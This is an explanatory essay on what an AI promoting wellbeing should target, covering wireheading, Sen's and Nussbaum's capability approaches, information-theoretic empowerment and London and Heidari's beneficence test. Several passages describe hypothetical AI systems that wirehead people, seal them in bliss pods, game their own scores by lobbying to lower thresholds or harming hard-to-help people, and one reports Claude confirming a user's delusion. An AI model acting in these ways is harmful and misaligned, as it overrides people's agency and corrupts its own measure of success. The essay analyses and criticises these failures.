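# Options, capabilities and human empowerment as targets for AI that promotes wellbeing

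## Wireheading and the ways to measure how well someone is doing

An AI system that acts for people's benefit needs some standard of what benefits them. The most obvious standard is felt wellbeing, which covers pleasure, pain, mood, and the satisfaction people report. But a capable enough system could raise felt wellbeing by wireheading, which means acting directly on a person's brain or mind without improving their life. One family of responses instead targets what people are able to do and be. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have proposed several versions of this target, which differ more than they first appear to.

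The word "wireheading" comes from early writing about wiring an electrode into the brain's pleasure centres. AI Safety Book's *Happiness*, a textbook section on AI systems that aim at human happiness, notes that it now also covers drugs and other routes to pleasure. Computer scientists also use the word for an AI that manipulates the measurement of its own reward, and *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) uses it in this sense. An AI that manipulates people is a separate problem.

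### Rats at the lever

In the early 1950s the psychologist James Olds, working at McGill University, put an electrode into a rat's brain and missed the spot he was aiming for. *James Olds* (Thompson, 1999), a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, reprints his own account of what followed. Whenever the rat went to one corner of a box, Olds gave it a mild shock through the electrode, and it kept going back to that corner. He could also steer it elsewhere by rewarding each step with another small shock. Then he withheld food for 24 hours and put the rat on a T-shaped track, with mash at both ends and stimulation halfway down the right arm. The rat stopped at the halfway point and never reached the food.

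In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, Olds and Milner (1954) let rats control the electrical stimulation of their own brains. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, for three hours each press of a lever sent a pulse into the rat's brain, and then for 30 minutes the lever did nothing. The researchers compared how much of each period the rat spent pressing. With the electrode in the septal area, a region near the middle of the brain, rats pressed frequently and for long periods. At some other sites the current made no difference, and at others the rats did everything they could to avoid it. The paper described septal stimulation's control over behaviour as "extreme, possibly exceeding that exercised by any other reward".

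The most famous number in this literature, 7,000 presses an hour, comes from Olds (1958), *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, where it is the top rate for one small region. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) wrongly attributes it to the 1954 paper. Rats that got nothing for pressing settled at about five presses an hour or fewer. Well-fed rats crossed an electrified grid to reach the lever, and they took far more painful shocks to the feet than rats a day without food would take to reach a meal. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again. The effect depended on where the electrode was. Another rat, with its electrode further forward in the brain, pressed about 1,000 times in a one-hour session and only about 1,000 times when it had a whole day.

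The experiments measured how hard a rat would work for stimulation, and an animal can work hard for something without enjoying it much. They therefore don't establish that the rats felt bliss, although Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, credits the 1954 paper with having brought pleasure into the brain. Olds also reported that when he switched the current off, the rat pressed the lever about seven times and went to sleep, which further weakens the case for bliss. The rats are weak evidence about what stimulation feels like, but good evidence that the brain's motivation system can be stimulated directly and that an animal able to do this may ignore things it needs to stay alive.

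### Why a happiness maximiser would take the same route

Suppose an AI always takes the action it expects to produce the most felt wellbeing. It could cure diseases or find people better jobs, but these methods are slow and often fail, and healthy people with good jobs still feel bad at times. AI Safety Book uses a calculation from the psychologist Paul Bloom, in which a seventy-year life contains around half a billion waking moments if each lasts about three seconds. Better housing improves some of these moments, but a sufficiently good electrode or drug could improve nearly all of them, and by more.

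If a score only adds up how people feel, nothing in it counts against using an electrode to make someone feel wonderful. That person may never write a novel and may stop seeing friends, but these losses affect the score only through how people feel about them. The person with the electrode still feels wonderful, and if the friends are upset, the AI can give them electrodes too.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* lists some forms this might take: compounds that flood the brain with dopamine, surgery that locks faces into permanent smiles, and virtual worlds that persuade people they are living perfect lives while their bodies waste away. The smiles are a different failure from the other two. Hibbard proposed in 2002 to build an AI that maximises human happiness, and *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) recounts an old objection that such an AI might count smiling faces and maximise those. Smiles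 are a bad measure of happiness, and a better measure would fix that problem. It would not help with the electrode, because the person with the electrode really does feel as good as the score implies. If something has gone wrong in that case, the fault lies in the choice of target.

This argument only applies to a system that is powerful enough to act on people's brains and has no other goal or constraint in the way, and AI Safety Book allows that properly trained AIs might never do it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* finds a milder version today in people who scroll on their phones for hours longer than they meant to. The comparison is loose, since much of that scrolling doesn't feel good, and an AI that tracked felt wellbeing would presumably discourage it. Still, the argument does show that the better an AI gets at raising people's felt wellbeing and nothing else, the less reason it has to do so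 by changing their circumstances.

Many people's reluctance to accept such an outcome owes something to a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick. *The Experience Machine* (1974) describes a tank in which electrodes would give you any experiences you liked, such as writing a great novel, while you believed they were really happening. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in for life. He argued that we want to do things, to be a certain kind of person and to have contact with something real, and that the tank provides none of these. The tank's experiences are richer than anything a rat gets from pressing a lever, but if Nozick is right, felt wellbeing still can't be all that matters to us.

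### Feelings, wants and opportunities

An AI meant to promote wellbeing could try to improve how people feel, help them get what they want, or expand what they are able to do and be.

If wellbeing consists in getting what you want, Nozick's experience machine seems at first to pose no problem, because someone who wants to write a novel and only seems to write one has not got what they wanted. The view also allows that people who don't care much about pleasure can have good lives. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) uses the philosopher Fred Feldman's example of Stoicus, who wants peace and quiet for their own sake, gets them, and plausibly has a good life without any sensory pleasure.

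This target is weak because wants can change. An AI that scores itself on satisfied desires can do well by giving people what they want, or by getting them to want what they already have. Hardship alone can also make people want less or become content with less, which is known as the problem of adaptive preferences. And some desires have little to do with the wellbeing of the person who has them. In *The Standard of Living*, the economist Amartya Sen (1985) gives the examples of acting for the glory of a football team or for the benefit of a great aunt.

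Sen proposed judging how well someone is doing by looking at their functionings and capabilities. A functioning is something a person does or is, such as taking part in public life or being well nourished. A capability is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning. Sen explains the difference with two people who are starving to the same degree, one because he is very poor and has no food, the other because he is fasting for religious reasons. Their functioning is the same as far as nourishment goes, but only the one who is fasting has the capability to be nourished. An AI that monitored only their bodies could not tell them apart, and if it fed them both by force, it would rescue the poor man but override the other man's choice to fast.

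A capability is a real opportunity, which a legal right alone doesn't guarantee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) describes a woman who has every legal right to vote but has no transport and lives 200 kilometres from the nearest polling station. She has the formal freedom to vote but lacks the capability. It also matters which opportunities a person can take up together. A poor single parent may be able to hold a job that feeds the family, or stay home and look after the children, but not both. This is why Sen's followers speak of a capability set, meaning all the combinations of functionings open to a person.

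Sen says that happiness is plainly valuable but not the only thing that counts, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* lists feeling happy as one functioning among others. The capability view can therefore easily object to the simplest kind of wireheading, in which someone lies in a tank permanently. That person has plenty of one functioning but has lost the opportunity for nearly all the others. Objecting is much harder if the person can leave the tank at any time, because they have kept all their old options and gained a new one.

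### Counting opportunities in bits

Sen did not want to reduce a capability set to one number. One life ranks above another if it has more of something valuable and no less of anything else, but this rule alone does not rank two lives that are each ahead in some respect. He was content with a partial ranking, and asked why anyone should give up "being vaguely right in favour of being precisely wrong". But engineers usually train an AI system to maximise a number, so computer scientists who want an AI to expand people's opportunities have looked for a number that measures those opportunities. Several of their measures use mutual information.

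In a simple example, a person has a panel with four buttons and a lamp that can glow in four colours. The state describes how things are at a given moment, which here is just the colour of the lamp. An action is something the person can do, such as pressing the second button. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of an agent taking each action in each state. Pressing one of the four buttons at random is a policy, and so is always pressing the second. A policy can describe a habit as well as a conscious plan.

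Mutual information measures, in bits, how much you learn about one thing by knowing another. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose a person out of your sight presses one of four buttons at random, and each button always turns a lamp a different colour. You can then work out from the colour which button was pressed. Without the lamp, you would need to ask two questions: whether the button was in the left-hand pair, and then whether it was the left one of its pair. So the lamp carries 2 bits about the action. If all four buttons turn the lamp green, you learn nothing from it about which one was pressed, so it carries 0 bits and the four buttons amount to one option.

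Real actions are less reliable than this. Take a two-way switch that should turn a light on or off, and suppose that 10% of the time the light does the opposite of what the person chose. A perfect switch would carry 1 bit if the person chose each setting half the time. This one carries about 0.53 bits:

1 + 0.1 × log₂(0.1) + 0.9 × log₂(0.9) ≈ 1 − 0.47 = 0.53

A 10% failure rate removes nearly half the information, because you can't tell which uses failed. In a thousand uses, about a hundred of the light's readings are wrong, and identifying them would take roughly 470 further yes-or-no answers. At a failure rate of 50%, the light has no connection with the person's choice and conveys no information. At 100%, it conveys 1 bit again, because the light always shows the opposite of the person's choice and you can work out the choice by reversing it.

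The number of bits also depends on the person's policy. If they always press the second button, a perfect four-colour panel carries 0 bits, because you already know which button it will be before you look. The measure called empowerment is based on the most information that could flow under any policy. One can instead measure how much flows under the policy the person actually follows. The two amounts differ widely for people who have options they don't use.

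### Five questions for any target

Anyone who proposes a target for such an AI, whether a philosopher's list or a number in bits, should be able to say how it does on five questions. The target's definition is often enough to answer questions 1, 2 and 3. Questions 4 and 5 are about kinds of people who are hard cases, and those who agree on the definition may still disagree about whether the target gives the right answer for them.

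1. Does the score fall when an AI makes a person blissful and passive? A score for felt wellbeing rises, which is the original problem.

2. Can an AI raise the score without giving people anything they value? Bits look vulnerable here. Four buttons that produce four shades of grey carry the same 2 bits as four buttons that bring food, a doctor, a friend and a taxi.

3. Does the score respond to how people feel? The panel carries 2 bits whether the person at it is cheerful or in agony.

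4. Does the score change for someone who keeps every option but no longer wants any of them? An AI might bring this about by accident, or because a person without wants is easier to serve.

5. What does the target imply for someone who freely chooses permanent bliss? AI Safety Book suggests that autonomy belongs among the things that are good for a person, so that we should rarely think a life goes better because somebody imposed an experience on it. That is a reason not to force the electrode on anyone. It also makes it awkward to refuse the electrode to an adult who understands what it does and asks for it. Nozick held that contact with reality matters whether or not we desire it, which would let us say that such a person is making a mistake, though not that anyone may stop them.

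## Sen's argument that contented people can still be deprived

Sen's case against judging lives by how people feel began in *Equality of What?* (1979), where he asked what a society should make equal if it wants to treat people as equals. He tested several answers by considering a disabled man who gets less satisfaction from money than other people do.

In the example, two people share a fixed income. The disabled man gets half as much satisfaction from any given amount as the other person, whom Sen calls a "pleasure-wizard". To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are 100 units of income, and x units bring the disabled man √x units of satisfaction and the pleasure-wizard 2√x.

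| Rule | Disabled man's income | Pleasure-wizard's income | Disabled man's satisfaction | Pleasure-wizard's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest total satisfaction | 20 | 80 | 4.5 | 17.9 |
| Equal resources | 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| Equal satisfaction | 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 8.9 |

To get the greatest total, you keep moving income to whoever gains more from the next unit. Here the transfers stop only when the pleasure-wizard has four times as much income, so the disabled man ends up with less money as well as less enjoyment of it. Sen grants that this won't happen with every disability. If an extra unit of income did more for the disabled man than for the other person, as it might if it helped pay for a wheelchair, the same rule would favour him.

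Equal resources is a simplified version of a proposal by the philosopher John Rawls, who compared people by their rights, liberties, income, wealth and other things that any rational person presumably wants. On this view, the disability makes no difference to what the man should get. Rawls worried that hard cases distort our judgement by arousing pity. Sen replied that the problem goes well beyond hard cases, because people's needs vary with their health, climate, work and body size. In his 1985 lectures, Sen gave the example of two poor people. One has more money and eats more, but is worse nourished because he has a parasitic disease and a fast metabolism. Household income is an even rougher guide to nourishment, since it doesn't show who in the family gets the food.

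Equal satisfaction looks like the best of the three rules for the disabled man, but it may give him nothing extra if he is cheerful. Sen supposes that he is, perhaps because he has a jolly disposition, doesn't hope for much, or expects a reward in the afterlife. If his temperament adds a constant 7.1 units of satisfaction in the invented numbers, both people have 14.1 units when the income is split evenly, so the equal-satisfaction rule leaves the split as it is. The greatest-total rule still gives him only 20 units of income, because his cheerfulness doesn't change how much satisfaction he gains from an extra unit of income.

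The cheerful disabled man still can't move around. Sen concluded that if he has a claim to help with that, it must rest on what he is able to do, since his feelings are fine and his resources match everyone else's. He named this missing consideration "basic capabilities". The argument works by elimination and depends on the intuition that the cheerful man still has a claim. Someone who thinks that only feelings matter can deny this, but they then have to accept that a ramp is worth building only for disabled people who mind not having one.

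### Why people come to want less

Sen's 1985 lectures are about people whose circumstances have made them content, rather than people who were born cheerful. He describes somebody who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but who has learned to be satisfied through religion, propaganda or cultural pressure. Sen doesn't believe such a person is doing well.

Measuring wellbeing by whether people's desires are fulfilled, rather than by how satisfied they are, doesn't solve the problem, because hardship affects desires too. Sen writes that "the defeated and the downtrodden come to lack the courage to desire things" that luckier people want without hesitation. This makes comparisons between people especially unreliable, since a destitute person who gets the little they dare to hope for can score as well as a rich person who gets a great deal.

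Some may object that it's paternalistic to overrule people who say they are content. Sen replies that being happy with something is different from valuing it, since you can learn to be happy without something you value. Respecting people's judgement therefore means asking what they would value on reflection, not just whether they are happy. This is a good reply when people still value what they have given up hope of getting. It is weaker when conditioning has changed their values, since a woman who sincerely believes that women shouldn't read will say, even on reflection, that illiteracy is no loss to her. Sen also allows for judging lives by standards that a society widely shares, but a society that conditions its members may well share the wrong standards.

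### From a cheerful temperament to an electrode

Whether the man's extra 7.1 units of satisfaction come from a sunny disposition or an electrode, they don't make him any more able to move around. An AI whose goal was to raise his satisfaction could build ramps or alter his mood, and would have no reason to prefer the ramps unless they raised his satisfaction more. If its goal were instead to expand what he can do, altering his mood would count only where a low mood was stopping him from doing things.

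Wireheading is in one way a better test of Sen's principle than his own examples. His contented poor person is also ill and overworked, so readers may doubt that such a person is really very happy, but a good enough electrode would remove that doubt. However, a wireheaded person could also be healthy, well fed and safe, and so less obviously deprived. To call that person deprived, you have to think that losing the chance to do other things is a deprivation in itself, even for someone who doesn't miss them.

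Sen's view is hard to turn into a score because he counts happiness as one functioning among many. A wireheaded life has more happiness than an ordinary one but less of nearly everything else, so neither life ranks above the other in his partial ranking.

Whether the electrode leaves a person better off depends on how much weight happiness gets relative to other functionings. Suppose it adds 5 points of happiness and takes away 20 points of other functionings. The person is worse off if a point of happiness counts for less than four points of the rest. Sen thinks rough ranges of weights like this are often enough to rank outcomes. They might be enough for a government, but a powerful AI may be able to add 500 points of happiness. Even a small weight on happiness would then favour the electrode. An AI that targets a weighted sum would therefore need a cap on how much happiness can count, or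 a minimum for each of the other functionings, as in Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities.

### Whose goals, and what they could have done

Sen separates a person's wellbeing from their agency, by which he means their pursuit of whatever goals they have. The two differ because some of people's goals don't benefit them personally. Someone who gives their life for a cause and succeeds has achieved a great deal as an agent without improving their own wellbeing. Sen also distinguishes two kinds of helping. He calls it sympathy when another person's misery upsets you, so that relieving it makes you better off too, and commitment when you help although it leaves you worse off overall.

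Sen also distinguishes what people achieve from what they are free to achieve. Suppose you choose A from four ways of life, and then the other three become unavailable. You still have the life you wanted. Sen thinks it reasonable to say that your standard of living has fallen a little, because choosing A over real alternatives is different from having only A.

These distinctions give an AI four possible targets. For a doctor deciding whether to work in a war zone, wellbeing is her own health and comfort, and her freedom to achieve wellbeing includes the safe hospital job she could take. Her achievement as an agent is the patients she treats, and her freedom as an agent includes being able to go. An AI that maximised her wellbeing would keep her at home, while one that protected her freedom as an agent would help her leave. "Expanding what people can do" covers both kinds of freedom, so a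 designer who adopts that target still has to decide what the AI should do when a person's goals are bad for them.

### Nussbaum on what happiness scales leave out

Martha Nussbaum, the philosopher who developed the capability approach with Sen, doubts that happiness scales measure a single thing. In *Mill between Aristotle & Bentham*, Nussbaum (2004) criticised the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham for ignoring kinds of human good such as activity and love. Bentham treated pleasure as one sensation that varies only in amount, such as how strong it is and how long it lasts. Nussbaum objects that the pleasure of eating a steak is quite unlike that of listening to Mahler's Tenth Symphony. In an interview quoted in Global Dashboard's *Can you measure eudaimonia?*, she makes the same point about writing, buying a nice dress and bringing up a child.

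This objection is weaker than it looks, because people often compare things that differ in kind, as when they choose between a concert and a restaurant. A scale may only need to record how good an experience feels overall. But if differences in kind do matter, an electrode that produced one uniform pleasure would be a poor substitute for a life with many kinds of pleasure.

Nussbaum's argument about pain is stronger. She takes from Aristotle the case of a brave soldier who faces death for a noble end. He feels no pleasure at the prospect, and the better his life has been, the more it hurts to think of losing it. Aristotle still counts him as happy, in the older sense of living a full and active life. The soldier's pain is appropriate because it reflects what he stands to lose. To remove that pain while he stayed in danger, an AI would have to hide the danger, make him care less about his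 life, or stop his caring from affecting how he feels. Grief for a friend is similar. And some pleasures are bad, such as pleasure in hurting others.

In *Who Is the Happy Warrior?*, Nussbaum (2008) applied these questions to modern psychology, including Martin Seligman's "positive psychology" movement and the work of Daniel Kahneman, which she connects with Bentham's tradition. She still takes feelings seriously. She thinks Aristotle said too little about pain and had no concept of depression, and she credits John Stuart Mill, who had been depressed himself, with making proper room for pleasure and relief from misery alongside a rich and active life.

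### Replies, and how far people really adapt

The economist Richard Layard defends happiness as the measure of policy. In *Happiness* (2005), he argued that people adapt to many limits on their outward activities but never get used to chronic pain or mental illness, so relieving these should be a top priority. He also warned that goals which can't be justified by how people feel invite paternalism. Layard treats adaptation as useful information about which harms are worst, while Sen treats it as a flaw in happiness as a measure.

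Sumner (1996), in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics*, tries to answer Sen while still basing wellbeing on happiness. He holds that happiness counts as wellbeing only if it is authentic, meaning that the person is informed about their life and that their values are their own and not the result of conditioning. This rules out the happiness of a contented victim of propaganda or of anyone an AI secretly wireheads. But a survey alone then can't measure wellbeing, because you also need to know how people came by their values. Adler (2013), in *Happiness Surveys and Public Policy*, is more modest and finds it more plausible to treat a measure of experience as an indicator of one aspect of wellbeing.

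The dispute's practical importance depends on how much deprived people adapt to their circumstances. Sen's best-known evidence, in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), is a survey conducted near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5% of widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with 2.5% of widows, although widows were an especially deprived group. The gap is large, but it concerns health rather than happiness, and some of the widows may have felt ill but thought it improper to complain.

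Studies of satisfaction itself mostly find that people adapt only partly or very little. Robert Biswas-Diener and Ed Diener (2001) interviewed 83 people who lived in Calcutta's slums, in its brothels or on its streets. Their average life satisfaction was 1.93 on a three-point scale where 2 was neutral, which is low but perhaps higher than an outsider would guess. Andrew Clark, Conchita D'Ambrosio and Simone Ghislandi (2016) found in data on almost 54,000 people in Germany from 1985 to 2012 that life satisfaction fell when people became poor and recovered little while they stayed poor. Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee (2008) studied disability, which is closer to Sen's 1979 example. They followed people in a British panel survey who became disabled, and estimated that they regained roughly 30% to 50% of their lost wellbeing, depending on the severity of the disability.

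So happiness surveys do pick up much deprivation, and Sen's fully contented pauper is probably rare. The German data can't settle this, since becoming poor as an adult is different from growing up with no idea that life could be otherwise. But even if people only ever adapted partially, satisfaction would remain a reliable sign of deprivation only while nobody was trying hard to raise it. People adapt partially because temperament and propaganda have limited power over how they feel, and an AI that maximised satisfaction would look for ways past those limits.

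### Satisfied users of a chatbot

Some recent evidence suggests that people approve of help that may work against them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Transcripts rarely show what someone values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and another graded this potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Over 95% of the grades fell within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

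About 0.076% of conversations, or 1 in 1,300, had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion about surveillance. Anthropic's summary of the study gives rates of 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions, where users handed over many of their decisions. Mild cases were much more common, between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 for each type. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the rate of moderate or severe potential was about 8% according to the paper's text, though a chart in Anthropic's summary shows a rate closer to 9.5%. For software development it was under 1%. Claude seldom pushed users into any of this, and instead told them what to do or say when they asked.

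Sharma and colleagues measured how users felt about such conversations in a separate sample of over 500,000 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three types, conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs up more often than average. When there were signs that the harm had happened, users who had acted against their values or taken on judgements that weren't theirs gave lower ratings than average. Some who had sent messages Claude wrote for them said things like "it wasn't me". Users who had come to believe something false still gave higher ratings than average. This is close to Sen's problem, because the ratings fell only when people could see that something had gone wrong.

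The evidence is limited because people who rate conversations aren't typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a better answer. A thumbs up also doesn't show much about how someone's life is going. Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the change was in Claude, its users or which conversations people chose to rate.

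Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that developers use to train chatbots by predicting which answers people will prefer. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 responses to each of 360 prompts written to invite disempowering answers. The responses it picked were disempowering about as often as those picked without it. Training on this model would therefore neither have fixed the problem on these prompts nor made it much worse.

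A capability measure might miss some of these cases too. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who values a forest, has no time to write to the authorities, and sends an AI-written comment that misstates their view. The person has lost no capability, because they could still have written their own comment, but their action doesn't express what they care about. Sharma and colleagues also don't count every lost skill as disempowering, since someone who has GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars may be no worse off.

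*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), an ethnographic study of 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore, links their habits to the agency they felt they were gaining. Sen's warning about self-reports applies to that feeling too. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) comes closer to measuring capability, because its two controlled studies tested how well people later solved problems without the AI. Those who had kept thinking for themselves while using it did better, though the studies could not establish that this was why.

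## Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities as a fixed target for AI

Sen left it to each society to decide which capabilities matter most. Nussbaum thinks that a theory of justice has to name them. In *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum (2011) lists ten that governments should secure for every citizen, because she thinks that a life without them falls short of human dignity:

1. Life: being able to live to a normal age.
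2. Bodily health: being able to have good health, food and shelter.
3. Bodily integrity: being able to move around freely, stay safe from assault, and make choices about sex and reproduction.
4. Senses, imagination and thought: being able to think and create with the help of an education, speak and worship freely, have pleasure, and avoid pointless pain.
5. Emotions: being able to love, grieve, and feel longing, gratitude and justified anger.
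6. Practical reason: being able to work out what a good life is and plan one's own.
7. Affiliation: being able to live with other people, care about them, and have their respect as an equal.
8. Other species: being able to live in relation to animals, plants and nature.
9. Play: being able to laugh, play and enjoy recreation.
10. Control over one's environment: being able to take part in politics, own property, and look for work on equal terms with others.

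### Rules for using the list

Each person has to reach a threshold on all ten capabilities. A high national average isn't enough if some people fall short, and more of one capability can't make up for too little of another. A citizen who is comfortable and well fed still has a claim against a government that restricts her religion. Nussbaum says little about what justice requires above the thresholds, though she thinks some capabilities have to be equal. Decent housing for everyone may be enough even if some people have better homes, but giving women half a vote would not be enough.

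Nussbaum wants governments to promote capability rather than functioning. They should make sure that people are able to eat well, vote and worship, and then leave them to decide whether to do so. The philosopher Richard Arneson disagrees about health, where he would have governments push people into healthier lives. Nussbaum also makes a few exceptions. Governments may require children to go to school, because their capabilities as adults depend on it, and nobody may sell themselves into slavery. Governments must also respect everyone, whether or not they ask for it, which rules out her imagined example of a state that gives each citizen a penny and humiliates anyone who won't pay it back.

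In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, Nussbaum (2003) also says the list is open to revision and that she expects criticism to change it. She keeps the items abstract so that countries can fill in the details differently, as Germany and the United States do with free speech.

Basic capabilities, in Nussbaum's terms, are the faculties people are born with, such as a baby's potential to learn a language. Internal capabilities are the skills and traits people develop from these, such as skill in arguing about politics. A combined capability is an internal capability plus circumstances that allow the person to use it. A good debater in a country that censors speech has the internal capability for political speech but not the combined one. The thresholds apply to combined capabilities.

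An AI could harm someone without taking away any of their opportunities. Nussbaum notes that people may lose an internal capability if they get no chance to use it. An assistant that wrote all of someone's letters and made all their decisions might cause the same loss, even if they were free to do these things themselves.

### A blissful person in a sealed pod

Suppose an AI seals a healthy woman in a pod. Machines feed her and treat any illness, and an electrode keeps her in constant bliss. She can never leave or contact anyone.

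| Capability | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Life | Passes | She can live as long as people outside, or longer |
| Bodily health | Passes on a loose reading | She is healthy and well fed, but has no say in it |
| Bodily integrity | Fails | She is safe from assault, but can't go anywhere |
| Senses, imagination and thought | Passes only on pleasure and pain | She can't study, publish or make anything |
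| Emotions | Fails | The electrode stops her from grieving or getting angry |
| Practical reason | Fails | She can't act on any plan for her life |
| Affiliation | Fails | She has no contact with other people |
| Other species | Fails | She has no contact with nature |
| Play | Passes on a loose reading | She may laugh and enjoy herself, but has nothing to play |
| Control over one's environment | Fails | She can't use a vote, a job or property, even if she keeps the legal rights |

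On a strict reading of the list, she passes only on the capability of life. Nussbaum thinks that practical reason and affiliation should be part of all the other capabilities. She says that people who are well nourished but have no part in planning their own nutrition are getting the kind of care we give infants.

The AI might try to improve these results by adding a virtual world, where the woman could paint, walk through forests and talk to simulated friends. This would help with imagination and play, but not with affiliation, which Nussbaum defines as living with and caring about other human beings, or with emotions, which include attachments to people and things outside ourselves. Convincing the woman that she was free wouldn't help either. Nussbaum agrees with the philosophers Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit that people should be able to count on keeping their capabilities, and she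 adds that a government can't achieve this by bewitching people into feeling secure.

The list gives feelings some weight, since item 4 covers pleasure and pain and item 5 covers fear and anxiety. But item 5 also protects the ability to grieve. An AI that made someone incapable of grief would push them below the threshold for that capability, however much better they felt.

Thresholds also deal with the problem that a powerful AI could add enough happiness to outweigh everything else. As an invented example, suppose each capability has a rating and a threshold of 6. A woman outside the pod has 8 on every item, for a total of 80. The woman in the pod might generously be given 10 for life, 10 for health, 500 for item 4 because of all the pleasure, and 0 for everything else, for a total of 520. An AI that maximises the total would therefore choose the pod. But if the AI has to minimise the total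 amount by which items fall below 6, the woman outside has a shortfall of 0 and the woman in the pod has one of 42, which raising her pleasure from 500 to 5,000 would not reduce.

A threshold limits how much of an item counts, but not how far an AI might go to make sure people reach it. An AI that tries to maximize the chance that everyone lives to a normal age always has a reason to remove one more risk. It might first eliminate faulty wiring and later mountaineering. The threshold for bodily integrity would stop it from locking everyone indoors, but might not protect mountaineering, because Nussbaum leaves most disputes about risky sports and hard drugs to politics.

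### Turning the list into instructions

Nussbaum leaves the exact thresholds to each country's constitution, courts and legislature, which should make them challenging but not so high that no country could meet them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no country meets hers yet, though she has suggested that Finland may be close. An AI that served many countries would need many sets of thresholds. If it had any influence over legislators, it could make its task easier by persuading them to lower the thresholds.

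The AI would also need to know what to do when it couldn't get everyone over every threshold. Some poor parents in India take their children out of school because the family needs the wages. Nussbaum calls such choices tragic, since either option wrongs someone, and asks how to make them unnecessary. The state of Kerala did so by offering flexible school hours and a midday meal worth more than the lost wages, and virtually wiped out illiteracy. An AI might be good at finding such solutions, but it would still have to set priorities in the meantime. Nussbaum suggests giving priority to capabilities that open up others, such as education or access to credit. This is sensible, but it brings back some of the weighing that the ban on trade-offs was meant to avoid.

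We mostly see what people do, which makes it hard to measure what they are able to do. Even Nussbaum infers from high turnout that people in the Indian state of Gujarat have political capabilities, while granting that someone may be fully able to vote and choose not to. An AI that scored itself on turnout would have a reason to pressure everyone to vote, including the Amish, who believe it is wrong to take part in politics. If it scored itself on legal rights, it could grant rights that people had no way to use. Nussbaum points out that women in many countries have a right to take part in politics but may face violence if they leave the house.

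The best-known capability measure, the United Nations' Human Development Index, is much cruder than Nussbaum's list. It combines only longevity, years of schooling and national income per head. A country of well-educated people living in pods, with machines doing all the work, could score very well. More detailed measures would be harder to cheat, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that collecting so much information about people's real options can be invasive.

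An AI that followed the list too literally might also change who is entitled to the capabilities. Nussbaum does not extend equal entitlements to people in a permanent vegetative state, because they are incapable of any active striving. She doesn't mean that anyone may put people into that state, but an AI scored on the share of entitled people above the thresholds could raise its score by doing so to the people who were hardest to help.

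Fixing the list permanently would also preserve its mistakes. For centuries, Nussbaum says, people failed to understand that bodily integrity includes a woman's right to refuse sex with her husband. An AI built around the moral opinions of 1800 might have left that right out for good. Allowing revision carries a risk too, because an AI might persuade people to drop whichever items were hardest to secure. Nussbaum thinks the list is right for every country, but she would use it to persuade countries, and would allow sanctions or force only against very grave crimes. An AI that imposed all ten items on a country whose voters had rejected one would violate item 10.

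### London and Heidari's test for whether an AI helps someone

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, use capabilities to define what it means for an AI to benefit someone. They start with all the ways of life open to a person, given her resources, her abilities and the society she lives in. Her "real freedom" consists of those that keep her above a threshold on every fundamental capability, for which they use Nussbaum's ten as their example. If r(b) gives the ratings of a way of life b on the ten capabilities, and θ gives the ten thresholds, then:

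real freedom = all available b for which r(b) ≥ θ on every capability

They also compare these ways of life by the person's considered values, not her passing wants. They discard a way of life if another available one is at least as good in every respect she values and better in at least one. Those that remain are her maximal life plans, the best lives she could lead by her own standards.

Suppose an old woman could live in her own house, at her daughter's home, or in a remote cottage where she wouldn't eat properly. Her real freedom includes the house and her daughter's home, but not the cottage. If she values independence and seeing friends, and the house is best for both, living there is her only maximal life plan.

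London and Heidari set two conditions for an AI's treatment of her. It must not take away all her real freedom, and for each of her maximal life plans it must leave her something at least as good by her own values. Closing off the cottage would meet both conditions. Making her move in with her daughter would meet the first but not the second, because it would leave her nothing as good as the house. The pod would violate both, unless she thought bliss was as good as living in her house.

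To benefit people, an AI must also improve something. London and Heidari call a benefit weak if it only serves passing wants, as when a smart speaker saves someone from reaching for their phone. A benefit is meaningful and counts as assistance if it improves a person's real freedom or her maximal life plans. An improvement leaves her with something at least as good as each option she had before, and something better than at least one of them. If the old woman's memory were failing, a meal planner that let her keep cooking for friends would count as assistance.

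Overriding someone's choice can also be assistance, but only in rare cases. London and Heidari give the example of pulling a distracted friend off a train that is going the wrong way. This is justified because you know where your friend wants to go, he has missed a relevant fact, there is no time to tell him, and a tug on the arm is proportionate. If any of these conditions fails, the paternalism is unjustified. Their example of unjustified paternalism is someone who installs a monitoring system for a relative who values privacy more than safety.

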